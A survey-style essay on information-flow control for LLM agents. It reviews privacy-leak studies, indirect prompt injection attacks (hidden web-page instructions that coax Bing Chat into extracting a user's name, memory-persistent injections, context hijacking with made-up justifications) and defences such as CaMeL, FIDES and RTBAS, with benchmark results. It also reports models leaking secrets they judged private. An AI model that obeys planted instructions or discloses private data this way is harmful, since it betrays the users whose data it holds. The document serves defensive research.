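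Still, plain language can express rules that are awkward to write as labels. Suppose Jane's calendar contains an appointment at a clinic. Her assistant may discuss it with the clinic's receptionist, but may tell Omar only that she is busy that afternoon. A single list of permitted readers for the calendar entry can't express this rule. A model that could make such distinctions might not need labels.

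### Contextual integrity

To test whether models had that understanding, researchers needed a definition of an appropriate disclosure. They found one in contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this theory, a disclosure respects privacy if it follows the norms of its setting, such as a hospital, a family or a workplace. Five details describe any flow of information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, give the example of John, who is discussing jobs with other companies and asks an agent to email his manager:

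| Detail | In John's case |
|---|---|
| Subject | John |
| Sender | John, through his agent |
| Recipient | John's manager |
| Type of information | His talks with other employers |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which the information moves) | An email, without John's explicit consent |

The agent has seen a lunch with a recruiter in John's calendar, and mentioning it in the email would break a norm. If the agent had learned of the lunch from the transcript of a meeting the manager attended, mentioning it would be acceptable.

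Contextual integrity also depends on the purpose for which data is used. A clinic may use a patient's medical history for treatment, but may not pass it to an insurer for marketing.

A reader set applies one rule to a piece of data wherever it goes. Contextual integrity is closer to how people think about privacy, but it requires a person or model to judge each flow separately.

### What models knew and what they did

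Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, built a test called ConfAIde with four levels of difficulty:

1. The model rates how sensitive people would consider ten types of information, such as a social security number.
2. It judges 98 flows, each combining a type of information, someone who collects it and a use. A second version turns each flow into a short story.
3. It reads 270 stories in which one person confides in a second, who later has a reason to tell a third. In one, Emma has secretly given Oliver blood transfusions for a rare disease, and Jack tells her that he has the same disease. The model writes Emma's reply.
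4. It reads 20 meeting transcripts. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, along with a fact that everyone needs, and then the colleague joins. The model writes a summary for everyone present or a list of tasks for the colleague.

The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's was 0.86 at the first level and 0.10 at the third. People preferred to keep the secret in all but 9 of the 270 third-level stories.

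The prompts at the last two levels told the models to respect privacy. GPT-4 still revealed the secret in at least one of ten attempts for 22% of the third-level stories, and ChatGPT did so for 93%. In the meeting summaries, GPT-4 leaked the secret 39% of the time on average and ChatGPT 57%.

When the team asked ChatGPT directly whether sharing the secret would be all right, it gave the wrong answer for only 4% of the stories, so a lack of knowledge did not cause its failures. Telling the models to reason step by step did not help. In about half of the failures the team examined, ChatGPT's reasoning mentioned privacy but its reply still revealed the secret. In another 38%, it assumed the third person already knew the secret.

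Shao and colleagues looked for the same gap in agents. They collected 493 flows that would break a norm from US privacy regulations, research on vulnerable groups and crowdworkers' suggestions. They used GPT-4 to expand each flow into a story, and then into a record of an agent's work that stopped just before the final email or post. They gave each model the same records and asked it, in separate tasks, to judge whether sending the information would be acceptable and to write the final message.

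With a prompt that told it to protect privacy, GPT-4 answered 99% of the questions correctly but leaked in 26% of its helpful messages. Llama-3-70B also scored 99% on the questions and leaked in 39%. Claude 3 Sonnet answered every question correctly and leaked in 38%. The privacy prompt made little difference, since GPT-4 leaked in 27% without it. Shao and colleagues counted only helpful messages in these leak rates because a model can avoid leaking by not doing the job.

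These scores are for older models, and they do not measure everyday leak rates because both teams wrote cases meant to provoke mistakes. The 2026 tests described earlier used different scenarios, so their figures do not show how much models have improved. They do show that newer models still break rules they know. In BARC-Bench, for example, GPT-6 Astra broke restrictions it had already found.

### Instructions from strangers

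ConfAIde and PrivacyLens involved no attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the attacker writes part of the model's context. It demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the browser.

The team hid instructions in web pages on their own computers, where nobody else would find them. One set told the chatbot to find out the user's real name, but not how. In a test, a team member posed as a journalist and asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked friendly questions about the journalist's work, and eventually learned a name. It then offered a link to a supposedly exclusive community. The link's address contained the name in scrambled form, so following it would have given the name to the attacker. Bing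 Chat ended the conversation if a user typed certain forbidden instructions, but it obeyed the same kind of instructions when it read them on a page.

The team also planted instructions in the comments of a software package, which changed what GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, suggested to someone using the package. The effect was much weaker in larger programs. To test attacks through email and memory, the team built mock applications with prepared data. In one, a malicious email made the assistant forward the attack to people in the user's address book. In another, the assistant saved the attack in its long-term notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, which compromised it again. Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks were possible but did not estimate how often they would succeed.

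An instruction to keep secrets sits in the same context as the attacker's text. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) measured how well such an instruction works, using an ordinary agent that had a user's full profile and was told to share only what the task required. When an outsider, such as a restaurant taking a booking, asked plainly for unrelated details, an agent running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of them. When the outsider added a made-up justification, the agent withheld only 45%. In one example, the outsider claimed that aliens had invaded and that the user's age would help save the Earth.

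Bagdasarian and colleagues call this context hijacking and consider it harder to prevent than the theft of a fixed secret, such as a password that the agent must never reveal to anyone. Contextual integrity is realistic because it lets the agent share private data with appropriate recipients, but attackers can exploit this flexibility. If the agent may share medical details with a doctor, an attacker only has to convince the agent that it is talking to one.

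Many developers responded by trying to improve the model's judgement. They marked untrusted text in the prompt, trained models on known attacks, or had another model screen the input. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of older attacks. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, which stop unsophisticated attempts. Models have also become harder to fool since then, but if the model's judgement is the only protection, nothing limits the damage when it fails.

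### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design that assumes the model will sometimes be fooled. Simon Willison, a software developer, divided the assistant into three parts:

| Part | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged model | The user's request and the names of stored results | Choose tool calls |
| Quarantined model | Untrusted text and a task to perform on it | Return text |
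| Controller (ordinary software) | Everything | Run tools, store results and pass text to the right place |

If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together like this:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the email and names the result VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name without showing it to the privileged model.
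3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model.
4. The quarantined model returns a summary. The controller stores it as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user reads it.

If the email contains an order to delete the user's mail, only the quarantined model reads the order. That model has no tools, so the summary may be wrong but the mail won't be deleted. Willison allowed one exception, in which the controller may pass an answer to the privileged model after checking that it is on a fixed list of categories. This keeps new instructions away from the privileged model, although an attacker might still influence which category it receives.

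Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker could also use a summary to persuade the user to paste scrambled private data into a website. But he expected asking the user to approve every action to work even less well, because people would soon click "OK" without reading.

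*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes another flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind found. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The controller then sends the document to the attacker, even though every step of the plan is correct. CaMeL, DeepMind's system, tracks where such values come from.

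### Passing on only what the task needs

The dual-LLM pattern keeps untrusted text away from the model that acts. In AirGapAgent, Bagdasarian and colleagues instead kept unnecessary private data away from the model that talks to outsiders. Let U be the user's data, t the task that the user sets and q a question from an outsider. The agent works in two stages:

U_min = M(t, U)

answer = A(q, t, U_min)

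The minimiser, M, is a language model that receives the user's task, privacy preferences and data, and selects the details the task needs, U_min. The conversational model, A, receives the task, the outsider's question, q, and U_min. Because M does not receive q, nothing the outsider writes can affect the selection, so a hijacked conversation can reveal no more than U_min. For a restaurant booking, U_min might include a phone number but not a medical history.

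Sometimes an honest outsider needs information that the user's request did not mention. A doctor's office, for instance, might ask about exercise habits. The agent can then ask the user, who may declassify that one detail by approving its release.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on 20 invented users, with 26 personal details each, and eight tasks, such as booking a table or preparing for a doctor's appointment. On the easier part of the test, they got these results:

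| Agent | Private details withheld, plain questions | Private details withheld, context hijacking | Needed details supplied, plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, ordinary agent | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4, ordinary agent | 93.8% | 31.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 97.0% | 86.8% | 78.9% |

The remaining leaks were of details that the minimiser had wrongly let through. It also withheld some details that the task needed, so Gemini Ultra supplied fewer of them. Gemini Ultra generated the labels for which details were appropriate to share, which may inflate its scores even though the researchers checked the labels.

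AirGapAgent's protection depends on a clear description of the task. Across the full test, it withheld 96.8% of private details in response to plain questions when given the exact task, but 68.6% when given only the general area, such as health or recommendations. For film recommendations, the figure fell from 95.7% to 50.0%. The minimiser can't identify which data to leave out without a clear statement of what the user wants, and people often give assistants vague requests.

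The test data was also unusually tidy, with separate profile entries for age, diet and medication that were easy to trim. Jane's design document is harder to trim because a passage needed for the comparison may also contain the most sensitive part of the design.

### Labels for the planner

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) applied information-flow control to a design much like Willison's. The system labels information as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, and outside sources are untrusted unless the user chooses to trust them, for example mail from colleagues. The system has no confidentiality labels.

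A planner, which is a language model, decides on one step at a time. An executor carries out the steps, and a security monitor controls what the planner sees:

1. The planner receives the request, the steps so far and any trusted results. It writes the next step in a fixed format that names a tool or another model and lists the inputs. To use an earlier result that it cannot see, it refers to the result by number.
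2. The monitor checks the format and rejects a malformed step.
3. The executor fetches the listed inputs, including untrusted ones, and runs the chosen tool or model on those inputs alone.
4. The monitor gives the output the join of the inputs' labels, so one untrusted input makes the whole output untrusted. It stores the output and adds a numbered reference to the plan.
5. Before the planner writes another step, the monitor shows it the trusted results and withholds the rest.

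In one example, the user asks the system to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two messages from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker asking for all the budgets. The planner sees only the colleagues' messages and notifies the manager. In another example, the system adds an untrusted medical text to a trusted clinical file and sends the result to a doctor. The merged file is untrusted, so the planner never reads it, but it can still have the file sent by referring to its number.

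Wu and colleagues stated a guarantee for this design and proved it. Let q be the request and π a sequence of steps. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two collections of information that contain the same trusted items but may differ in the untrusted ones. Then, for every such q, π, Q₁ and Q₂:

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

Changing the untrusted information cannot make any plan more or less likely, which is noninterference applied to integrity. The property is stated in terms of probabilities because a language model may plan differently each time it runs. The proof works for any model because it assumes a model may do anything once it has read untrusted text.

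Wu and colleagues' guarantee excludes attacks that make a tool or model unavailable, but their system requests a new step from the planner whenever one fails. If an attacker's text could make a step fail, it could change the plan without the planner reading the text. This would be an implicit flow of the kind Denning described.

In a test with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4 Turbo, and 44.5% when the researchers strengthened the wording. None succeeded against the new system with any of the four models tested. The researchers had labelled every tool result as untrusted, so no attack reached the planner, and the result mainly confirms that the monitor worked. On separate tests of tool use, GPT-4 Turbo did at least as well in the new system as in an ordinary agent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 80% to 60% on one of them.

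### What the separation left open

Some tasks require the planner to read untrusted text. Suppose Jane asks her assistant to follow the submission instructions on a conference website. The plan depends on those instructions, so a planner that cannot read the site cannot finish it. Jane could mark the site as trusted, but that would also cover any instructions an attacker had added to the page.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers which steps the system takes, but not all the data that passes through them. If a step takes Bob's address from untrusted notes by number, the address can change without changing the plan. Willison sketched a design with no formal guarantee. AirGapAgent keeps the outsider from influencing which data is selected, but it relies on a language model to select the right data.

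The three designs also didn't share a set of labels for both secrecy and trust. In Microsoft's example, Priya's sales figures and Marco's curious email both come from Alex's colleagues. If Alex trusts mail from colleagues, the planner in Wu et al. may read both messages and include the figures in a reply to Marco.

Jane's search for related papers exposes the same gap. AirGapAgent's minimiser would pass on the design document because the task needs it. In Willison's design, the quarantined model could pick search terms from the document, and the controller would send them to the search engine without showing them to the privileged model. Wu and colleagues' monitor would let the planner read the document, since Jane trusts it, and the planner could then put a confidential phrase in the search. To prevent such leaks, the system would need to record that only Jane and Omar may read the document,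 apply that restriction to any search terms drawn from it, and check who will receive the search before sending it.

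## 2025: labels checked outside the model

Three systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, Microsoft's FIDES and Carnegie Mellon University's RTBAS, label each piece of data with who may read it and how far its source can be trusted. They carry these labels through the agent's work and check them before a tool call runs. Ordinary software does the checking, so planted text that fools the model can't turn it off. The designs differ mainly in how much the planning model may read.

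### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the two models of the dual-LLM pattern, but the privileged model turns the user's request into a small program. Willison explains that the designers chose a restricted form of Python because every available model writes Python well. Suppose Jane asks her assistant to remind Omar about a meeting, and says that his address is in her latest email. The program might look like this:

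```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Omar's address?",
                                message, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="Our meeting is tomorrow.")
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. These tags record where a value came from and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their tags. Here, an outsider may have written `message`, so `address` is untrusted too, even though it has the form of an email address.

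Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy for that tool. The policies might always let the program read the latest email, but require the user's approval before it sends mail to anyone the user doesn't already trust. This fixes the flaw that DeepMind's researchers found in Willison's design, because the interpreter tracks where the address came from and won't use an untrusted one without approval.

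The design also keeps the user's files and mail from the company that runs the privileged model, because that model sees only the request. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer could handle the private text.

CaMeL has two main drawbacks. The first is inflexibility. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, so it could not follow the submission instructions that Jane wants it to read on a conference website. The second is that someone has to write and maintain its policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still has trouble thinking such policies through. Policies that are too strict also bring back the constant requests for approval that he warned about in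 2023.

### FIDES: labels in the agent loop

FIDES, which Microsoft has since made available as a product feature, keeps the usual agent loop. The planning model chooses one step at a time and can react to what it finds. Costa and colleagues give every message, tool result and argument a pair of labels, one for integrity and one for its readers. The system prompt and the user's message start as (trusted, everyone) by default. The loop then works like this:

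1. A tool returns a result. The system replaces the context label with the join of the old context label and the result's label.
2. The model reads the context and proposes a tool call. Nobody can tell which parts of the context shaped its choice, so the call and every argument the model wrote get the whole context label.
3. The system checks the call against a policy. If the call fails, the system does not run it, and the planner receives a notice so that it can try something else.
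4. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool read. Whatever the tool writes gets the same label.

The last rule prevents laundering. Without it, an agent could save a secret to a file and read it back as public text.

Two checks do most of the work:

- **Integrity:** the call and its arguments must be trusted.
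- **Confidentiality:** for each piece of data a in an outgoing message, recipients ⊆ R(a), where R(a) is the set of people allowed to read a.

The confidentiality check prevents the agent's actions from sending data to anyone outside the reader set. This limits the damage from a planted instruction, but the instruction can still determine the agent's next action. The integrity check prevents untrusted text from determining that action.

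A system can require an action to pass both checks or just one. If one is enough, private data may go to someone outside its reader set as long as nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. Costa and colleagues compare this to robust declassification, assuming that an agent that has read only trusted material is doing what its user intended.

### The labels on Jane's summary

These rules settle what Jane's assistant may do. The design document is (trusted, {Jane, Omar}), and the papers are (untrusted, everyone). The budget note that the assistant opens by mistake is (trusted, {Jane, Lena}). Suppose the assistant searches for papers first and reads everything straight into its context:

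| What the agent reads | Label of the material | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Jane's request | (trusted, everyone) | (trusted, everyone) |
| The papers | (untrusted, everyone) | (untrusted, everyone) |
| The design document | (trusted, {Jane, Omar}) | (untrusted, {Jane, Omar}) |
| The budget note | (trusted, {Jane, Lena}) | (untrusted, {Jane}) |

Anything the model writes carries the context label of that moment, which gives these results:

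| Attempted action | Label | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search, before reading anything but the request | (trusted, everyone) | Pass | Pass |
| Another search, after the design document | (untrusted, {Jane, Omar}) | Fail | Fail |
| Summary to Omar, before the budget note | (untrusted, {Jane, Omar}) | Pass | Fail |
| Summary to the attacker's address, before the budget note | (untrusted, {Jane, Omar}) | Fail | Fail |
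| Summary to Omar, after the budget note | (untrusted, {Jane}) | Fail | Fail |

A system that used only the confidentiality check would deliver Omar's summary and stop the theft. Requiring both checks would also block the email Jane asked for, because the assistant had read papers that anyone could have written. Once the budget note is in the context, Omar can't receive the summary under either check.

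The order of the steps matters too. If the assistant opened the design document before its first search, the search would fail the confidentiality check, since the search company is not in the document's reader set. But the context would still be trusted at that point, so a policy that requires only one of the two checks to pass would allow the search.

### Hiding results in variables

To avoid these dead ends, FIDES stores some tool results as variables, as the dual-LLM pattern does, but only when necessary. The system compares the label of each part of a result with the context label. If a part would make the context label stricter, the system stores it as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, along with the rest of the result. In a list of emails, for instance, the planner might see dates and senders but only variable names for the subjects and messages.

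When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, the software inserts the variable's contents along with their own label. A tool call chosen in a trusted context can therefore include untrusted text. For example, a policy might require a trusted context for deciding to send a message and choosing its recipient, but allow the message itself to draw on a web page.

With variables, Jane's request goes like this:

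1. The planner, which has read only the request, searches for papers. The system stores them as PAPERS, labelled (untrusted, everyone).
2. The planner opens the design document and, by mistake, the budget note. The system stores them as DESIGN and BUDGET, with their own labels.
3. The planner asks a quarantined model to compare PAPERS with DESIGN. The system stores the answer as SUMMARY and labels it with the join, (untrusted, {Jane, Omar}).
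4. The planner asks the mail tool to send SUMMARY to Omar.

The context label is still (trusted, everyone) at the end. The confidentiality check now depends on what went into each message:

| Attempted action | Label of the data | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| SUMMARY to Omar | (untrusted, {Jane, Omar}) | Pass |
| SUMMARY to the attacker's address | (untrusted, {Jane, Omar}) | Fail |
| Search terms written from Jane's request | (trusted, everyone) | Pass |
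| Search terms that a quarantined model took from DESIGN | (trusted, {Jane, Omar}) | Fail |
| A summary that also draws on BUDGET, to Omar | (untrusted, {Jane}) | Fail |

Opening the budget note no longer matters, because SUMMARY is not derived from it. Only the quarantined model reads the hidden line in the paper, so the line cannot determine who receives the summary.

Variables make an either-check policy more permissive. They keep the planner's context trusted, so its decisions always pass an integrity check that ignores the labels of the arguments. An either-check policy with that kind of integrity check protects secrets better against attackers than against the model's own mistakes. If the planner typed the wrong address, the policy would allow SUMMARY to be sent there. It would also let Alex's assistant send Marco the sales figures if all of Alex's mail counted as trusted.

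### Letting the planner learn one bit

Sometimes the planner needs the contents of a variable. It can open the variable, but the context label then rises as usual. FIDES also lets the planner query a quarantined model about the variable and restrict the form of the answer.

In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user wants to book a room in a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The reviews are untrusted, so the system stores them in a variable. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the rating is above 4, reads only the answer, "true", and books the room. Someone who posts a fake review might change that answer, but could not make the agent book a different hotel or forward the user's mail.

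FIDES can include the type of an answer in its label. An answer of true or false carries at most one bit of information, a choice among eight options carries at most three, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can then accept an untrusted true-or-false answer where it would reject untrusted text, which is a small, controlled endorsement. The same method can declassify a small amount of private data, but the amounts add up, and twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility among a million.

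### Testing on AgentDojo

Researchers usually compare these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack messaging, with 97 user tasks such as paying a bill or booking a restaurant. It also places an attacker's instructions, such as to send the attacker money, in emails, reviews or web pages that the agent will read. After each run, a program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it followed the attacker's instructions.

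Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. They used an attack that names the agent's tools and tells the model which calls to make. With GPT-4o, they counted these successes:

| Agent | Successful injections |
|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policy checks | 152 |
| Basic planner that first removes tools the task doesn't need | 20 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 |
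| Basic planner or FIDES, with policy checks | 0 |

The 21 successful attacks on FIDES worked because the planner could read untrusted variables and then take any action. Turning on the checks also reduced successful attacks on the basic planner to zero, so the checks stop the attacks, while the variables mainly help the agent complete more of its work.

The counts leave out some cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks. In a few, the policy had blocked a harmful call that the agent requested. In others, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular place in its reply. FIDES is not designed to prevent that, although it labels the text as untrusted, so an application could warn the user.

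The result of zero successful attacks depends on the labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This clearly tests whether the checks work when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

The checks also cost completed tasks. These are the percentages without any attack:

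| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic planner, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic planner, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, basic planner, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, basic planner, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

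With GPT-4o, FIDES had a task completion rate 16 percentage points lower than the unprotected planner's in the workspace environment, 29 points lower in travel, and about 46 points lower in banking and Slack. More than 40% of banking and Slack tasks require the planner to act on what it reads, compared with 10% in travel and 5% in the workspace. For example, a bank customer may ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Once the agent reads the untrusted file, the policy blocks it from scheduling a payment. Costa and colleagues count most of these failures as intended.

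In travel, the basic planner did better than FIDES under the same checks. Many travel tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaves, so the checks had little effect on the basic planner's results. GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, while o1 used them better and narrowed the gap. A few completed tasks were lucky guesses, as when one planner recommended the right hotel without seeing any of the ratings.

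The test is weaker evidence about secrecy than about hijacking. Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data, so trusted private data went straight into the context. They assumed that only an email's sender and recipients could read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also let the agent send an email that passed either check, but banned untrusted links in emails that relied on the confidentiality check. The results don't show how many tasks FIDES would complete if it hid private data too, or how often it would stop a model from mistakenly sending private data to the wrong person.

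CaMeL lost fewer tasks than FIDES in separate tests, but the tests used different models and policies, so they do not show which design is better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for. An earlier account, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), gives a completion rate of 67%.

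### Counting approvals

These results date from 2025, when models were weaker than those of late 2026. Kolluri and colleagues reran FIDES on o3-mini and o4-mini, also from 2025, and questioned how researchers measure how much the checks hinder an agent. Earlier tests compared a protected agent that had to work without help with an unprotected one that could act without restriction. In practice, a careful company would make the unprotected agent ask a person before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many approvals each agent needed on the tasks it completed, and what share of all tasks it completed without any.

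With o3-mini, the basic agent needed an average of 48.2 human approvals per benchmark run. Adding labels and checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. The share of tasks completed without approval rose from 24.3% to 35.5% with labels and checks, and to 50.1% with FIDES.

Kolluri and colleagues also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies. The planner must give a reason for opening a variable and list its next steps. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions, as FIDES would require. PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without approval on o3-mini. On o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

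PRUDENTIA has no matching option to declassify a whole piece of private data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether sharing data is appropriate depends on the situation, so they prefer to ask about each disclosure.

Another concern, raised by Narisetty and colleagues at a security start-up, is that researchers tested CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS mainly against fixed lists of attacks. Model-based defences also looked strong in such tests until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a related system that checks tool calls against access rules. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. However, they used one small model and one kind of attack, and the new wording may simply have been less persuasive. Someone attacking a label-based system would probably look for a source with the wrong label,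 trick the user into approving an action, or use a route that the labels do not cover.

### RTBAS: asking when the labels cannot decide

RTBAS takes approvals as its starting point. OpenAI's custom GPTs asked users to confirm every tool call, according to Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*. They wanted a system that would run safe calls by itself and ask only when the labels could not show that a call was safe. It has no variables. Before each step, it hides parts of the context that the step doesn't need:

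1. A screener looks through the agent's history and selects the parts that matter for the next step.
2. The system computes ℓ, the join of the labels of those parts.
3. It hides every part of the history that may not flow to ℓ.
4. The model reads what is left and proposes a tool call.
5. If the policy allows that call from a context labelled ℓ, the system runs it. Otherwise, it asks the user.
6. The result gets the join of ℓ and the tool's own label.

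In Jane's case, the screener should select the papers and the design document, which gives ℓ = (untrusted, {Jane, Omar}). The system hides the budget note because Omar isn't allowed to read it, so the confidentiality check allows the summary to go to him.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that reads the history and identifies the relevant parts. The other measures attention, the weight a model gives each piece of input as it produces each piece of output. It has the agent draft its next message, runs a small open model over the text to get the weights, and uses a neural network to pick out the parts that mattered. The agent then rewrites the message with the other parts hidden.

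If the screener selects too much, the user gets unnecessary questions, and if it selects too little, the agent may lack something it needs. Neither mistake lets the model read anything stricter than ℓ. But the screener reads the whole history, including any planted text, so an attacker may influence what it selects.

Zhong and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 629 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, skipping any call that would have needed approval. No attack that broke the policy succeeded, and the agent completed almost as many tasks under attack as an unprotected one. One attack got past the labels because it was in text the user had written, which the system trusted. With no attack, completed tasks fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. On the Slack tasks, many of which involve acting on web pages, the agent completed only 22% and 33%,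 respectively.

The team also tested secrecy directly, with 37 handmade tasks in payments, flight booking and shopping. There was no attacker, but the earlier conversation often contained private data such as card numbers. A system that asked every time raised an unnecessary question in 11 tasks. RTBAS did so in 3 tasks with the language-model screener and 6 with the attention screener. A system that hid all private data and never asked went wrong in 19 tasks, for example by trying to book a flight without the card number. With each screener, RTBAS failed to ask a necessary question in 4 tasks.

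These are small numbers, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves. On the banking tasks, the language-model screener also roughly doubled the price and the running time, which rose from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

### When everything ends up restricted

Variables and screeners both address over-labelling, the label creep that made earlier systems so restrictive. An assistant that reads Jane's mail, her colleagues' files and a few web pages will soon have a context labelled (untrusted, {Jane}), and can then write only to Jane. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, because once every output carries every label, the labels no longer distinguish one output from another.

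*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 140 cases where nothing from the source reached the output, and FIDES still reported a flow in 94. NeuroTaint, the tracker that the paper proposes, reported a flow in one. NeuroTaint did worse than FIDES in a group of 14 cases that mixed several sources or overlapping topics, where it raised false alarms in all 14 and FIDES raised them in 9. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes NeuroTaint as following labels through both the model and the ordinary software around it.

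One remedy is to find out which inputs an answer needs. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2024) describes a system that looks for a smaller set of inputs that produces an answer about as good as the original. The system regenerates the answer from that set alone and gives it only those inputs' labels. If Jane's summary is just as good without the budget note, Omar can have the version written without it. The model can't copy anything from the note into that version because it never sees the note while writing it.

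Zhong and colleagues point out that if the search tries every combination of inputs, each added input doubles the work. A faster version tries combinations of labels instead, which they estimate takes 16 to 64 extra model calls for four to six levels. RTBAS makes its selection in one pass.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three other directions for research:

- **Graded labels** would estimate how much an output reveals about each input. Omar's summary might reveal a great deal about the design document and almost nothing about the budget note.
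- **Causal tests** would remove or change an input and measure how much the agent's actions change.
- **Studying the model's internal workings** might show how it combined its inputs, so that labels could follow the actual computation.

Graded labels would require someone to decide how much leakage is acceptable, and the amount of information leaked is a poor guide to the harm, since even a single bit, such as whether Jane's project will be cancelled, can be harmful to leak. Causal tests sample the model's behaviour, so they can miss an influence that appears only with unusual inputs. The ordinary join is crude, but it doesn't depend on an estimate of what the model did.

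Finer labels also help. A system can label each field of an email separately, or label web text by the site it came from. But a model's context doesn't mark where one label should end and another begin, so the system's designers have to decide.

### Side channels and explicit secrecy

Labels follow data, but an agent can also reveal a secret through its actions. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in CaMeL itself, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error that an attacker can trigger. The paper also discusses a timing leak, which CaMeL's software reduces.

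Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, explain how these leaks work. A program might fetch a web page once for every unit in a secret number. The web address contains nothing private, but the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Or a step might fail only when a secret meets some condition, stopping the program before it fetches the page. The site's owner then learns one bit from the missing visit. Fenton's three-line program from the 1970s leaked its secret in much the same way, by skipping an action.

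Because CaMeL's plan is a program with visible loops and branches, the old remedies still apply. Tallam and Miller recommend a strict mode in which a loop that depends on a secret may not change anything outside the program unless the user agrees. The system could also limit repetitions, combine repeated requests into one, return errors as ordinary values and make sensitive steps always take the same time. These measures slow the agent or stop some harmless programs.

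Tallam and Miller also want a computer-checked proof that CaMeL satisfies noninterference. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) could provide a foundation for one. It defines a small language for agent programs and implements it in Lean, a language for writing such proofs. The paper also connects the implementation to AgentDojo, so the benchmark's tasks and attacks run on it unchanged.

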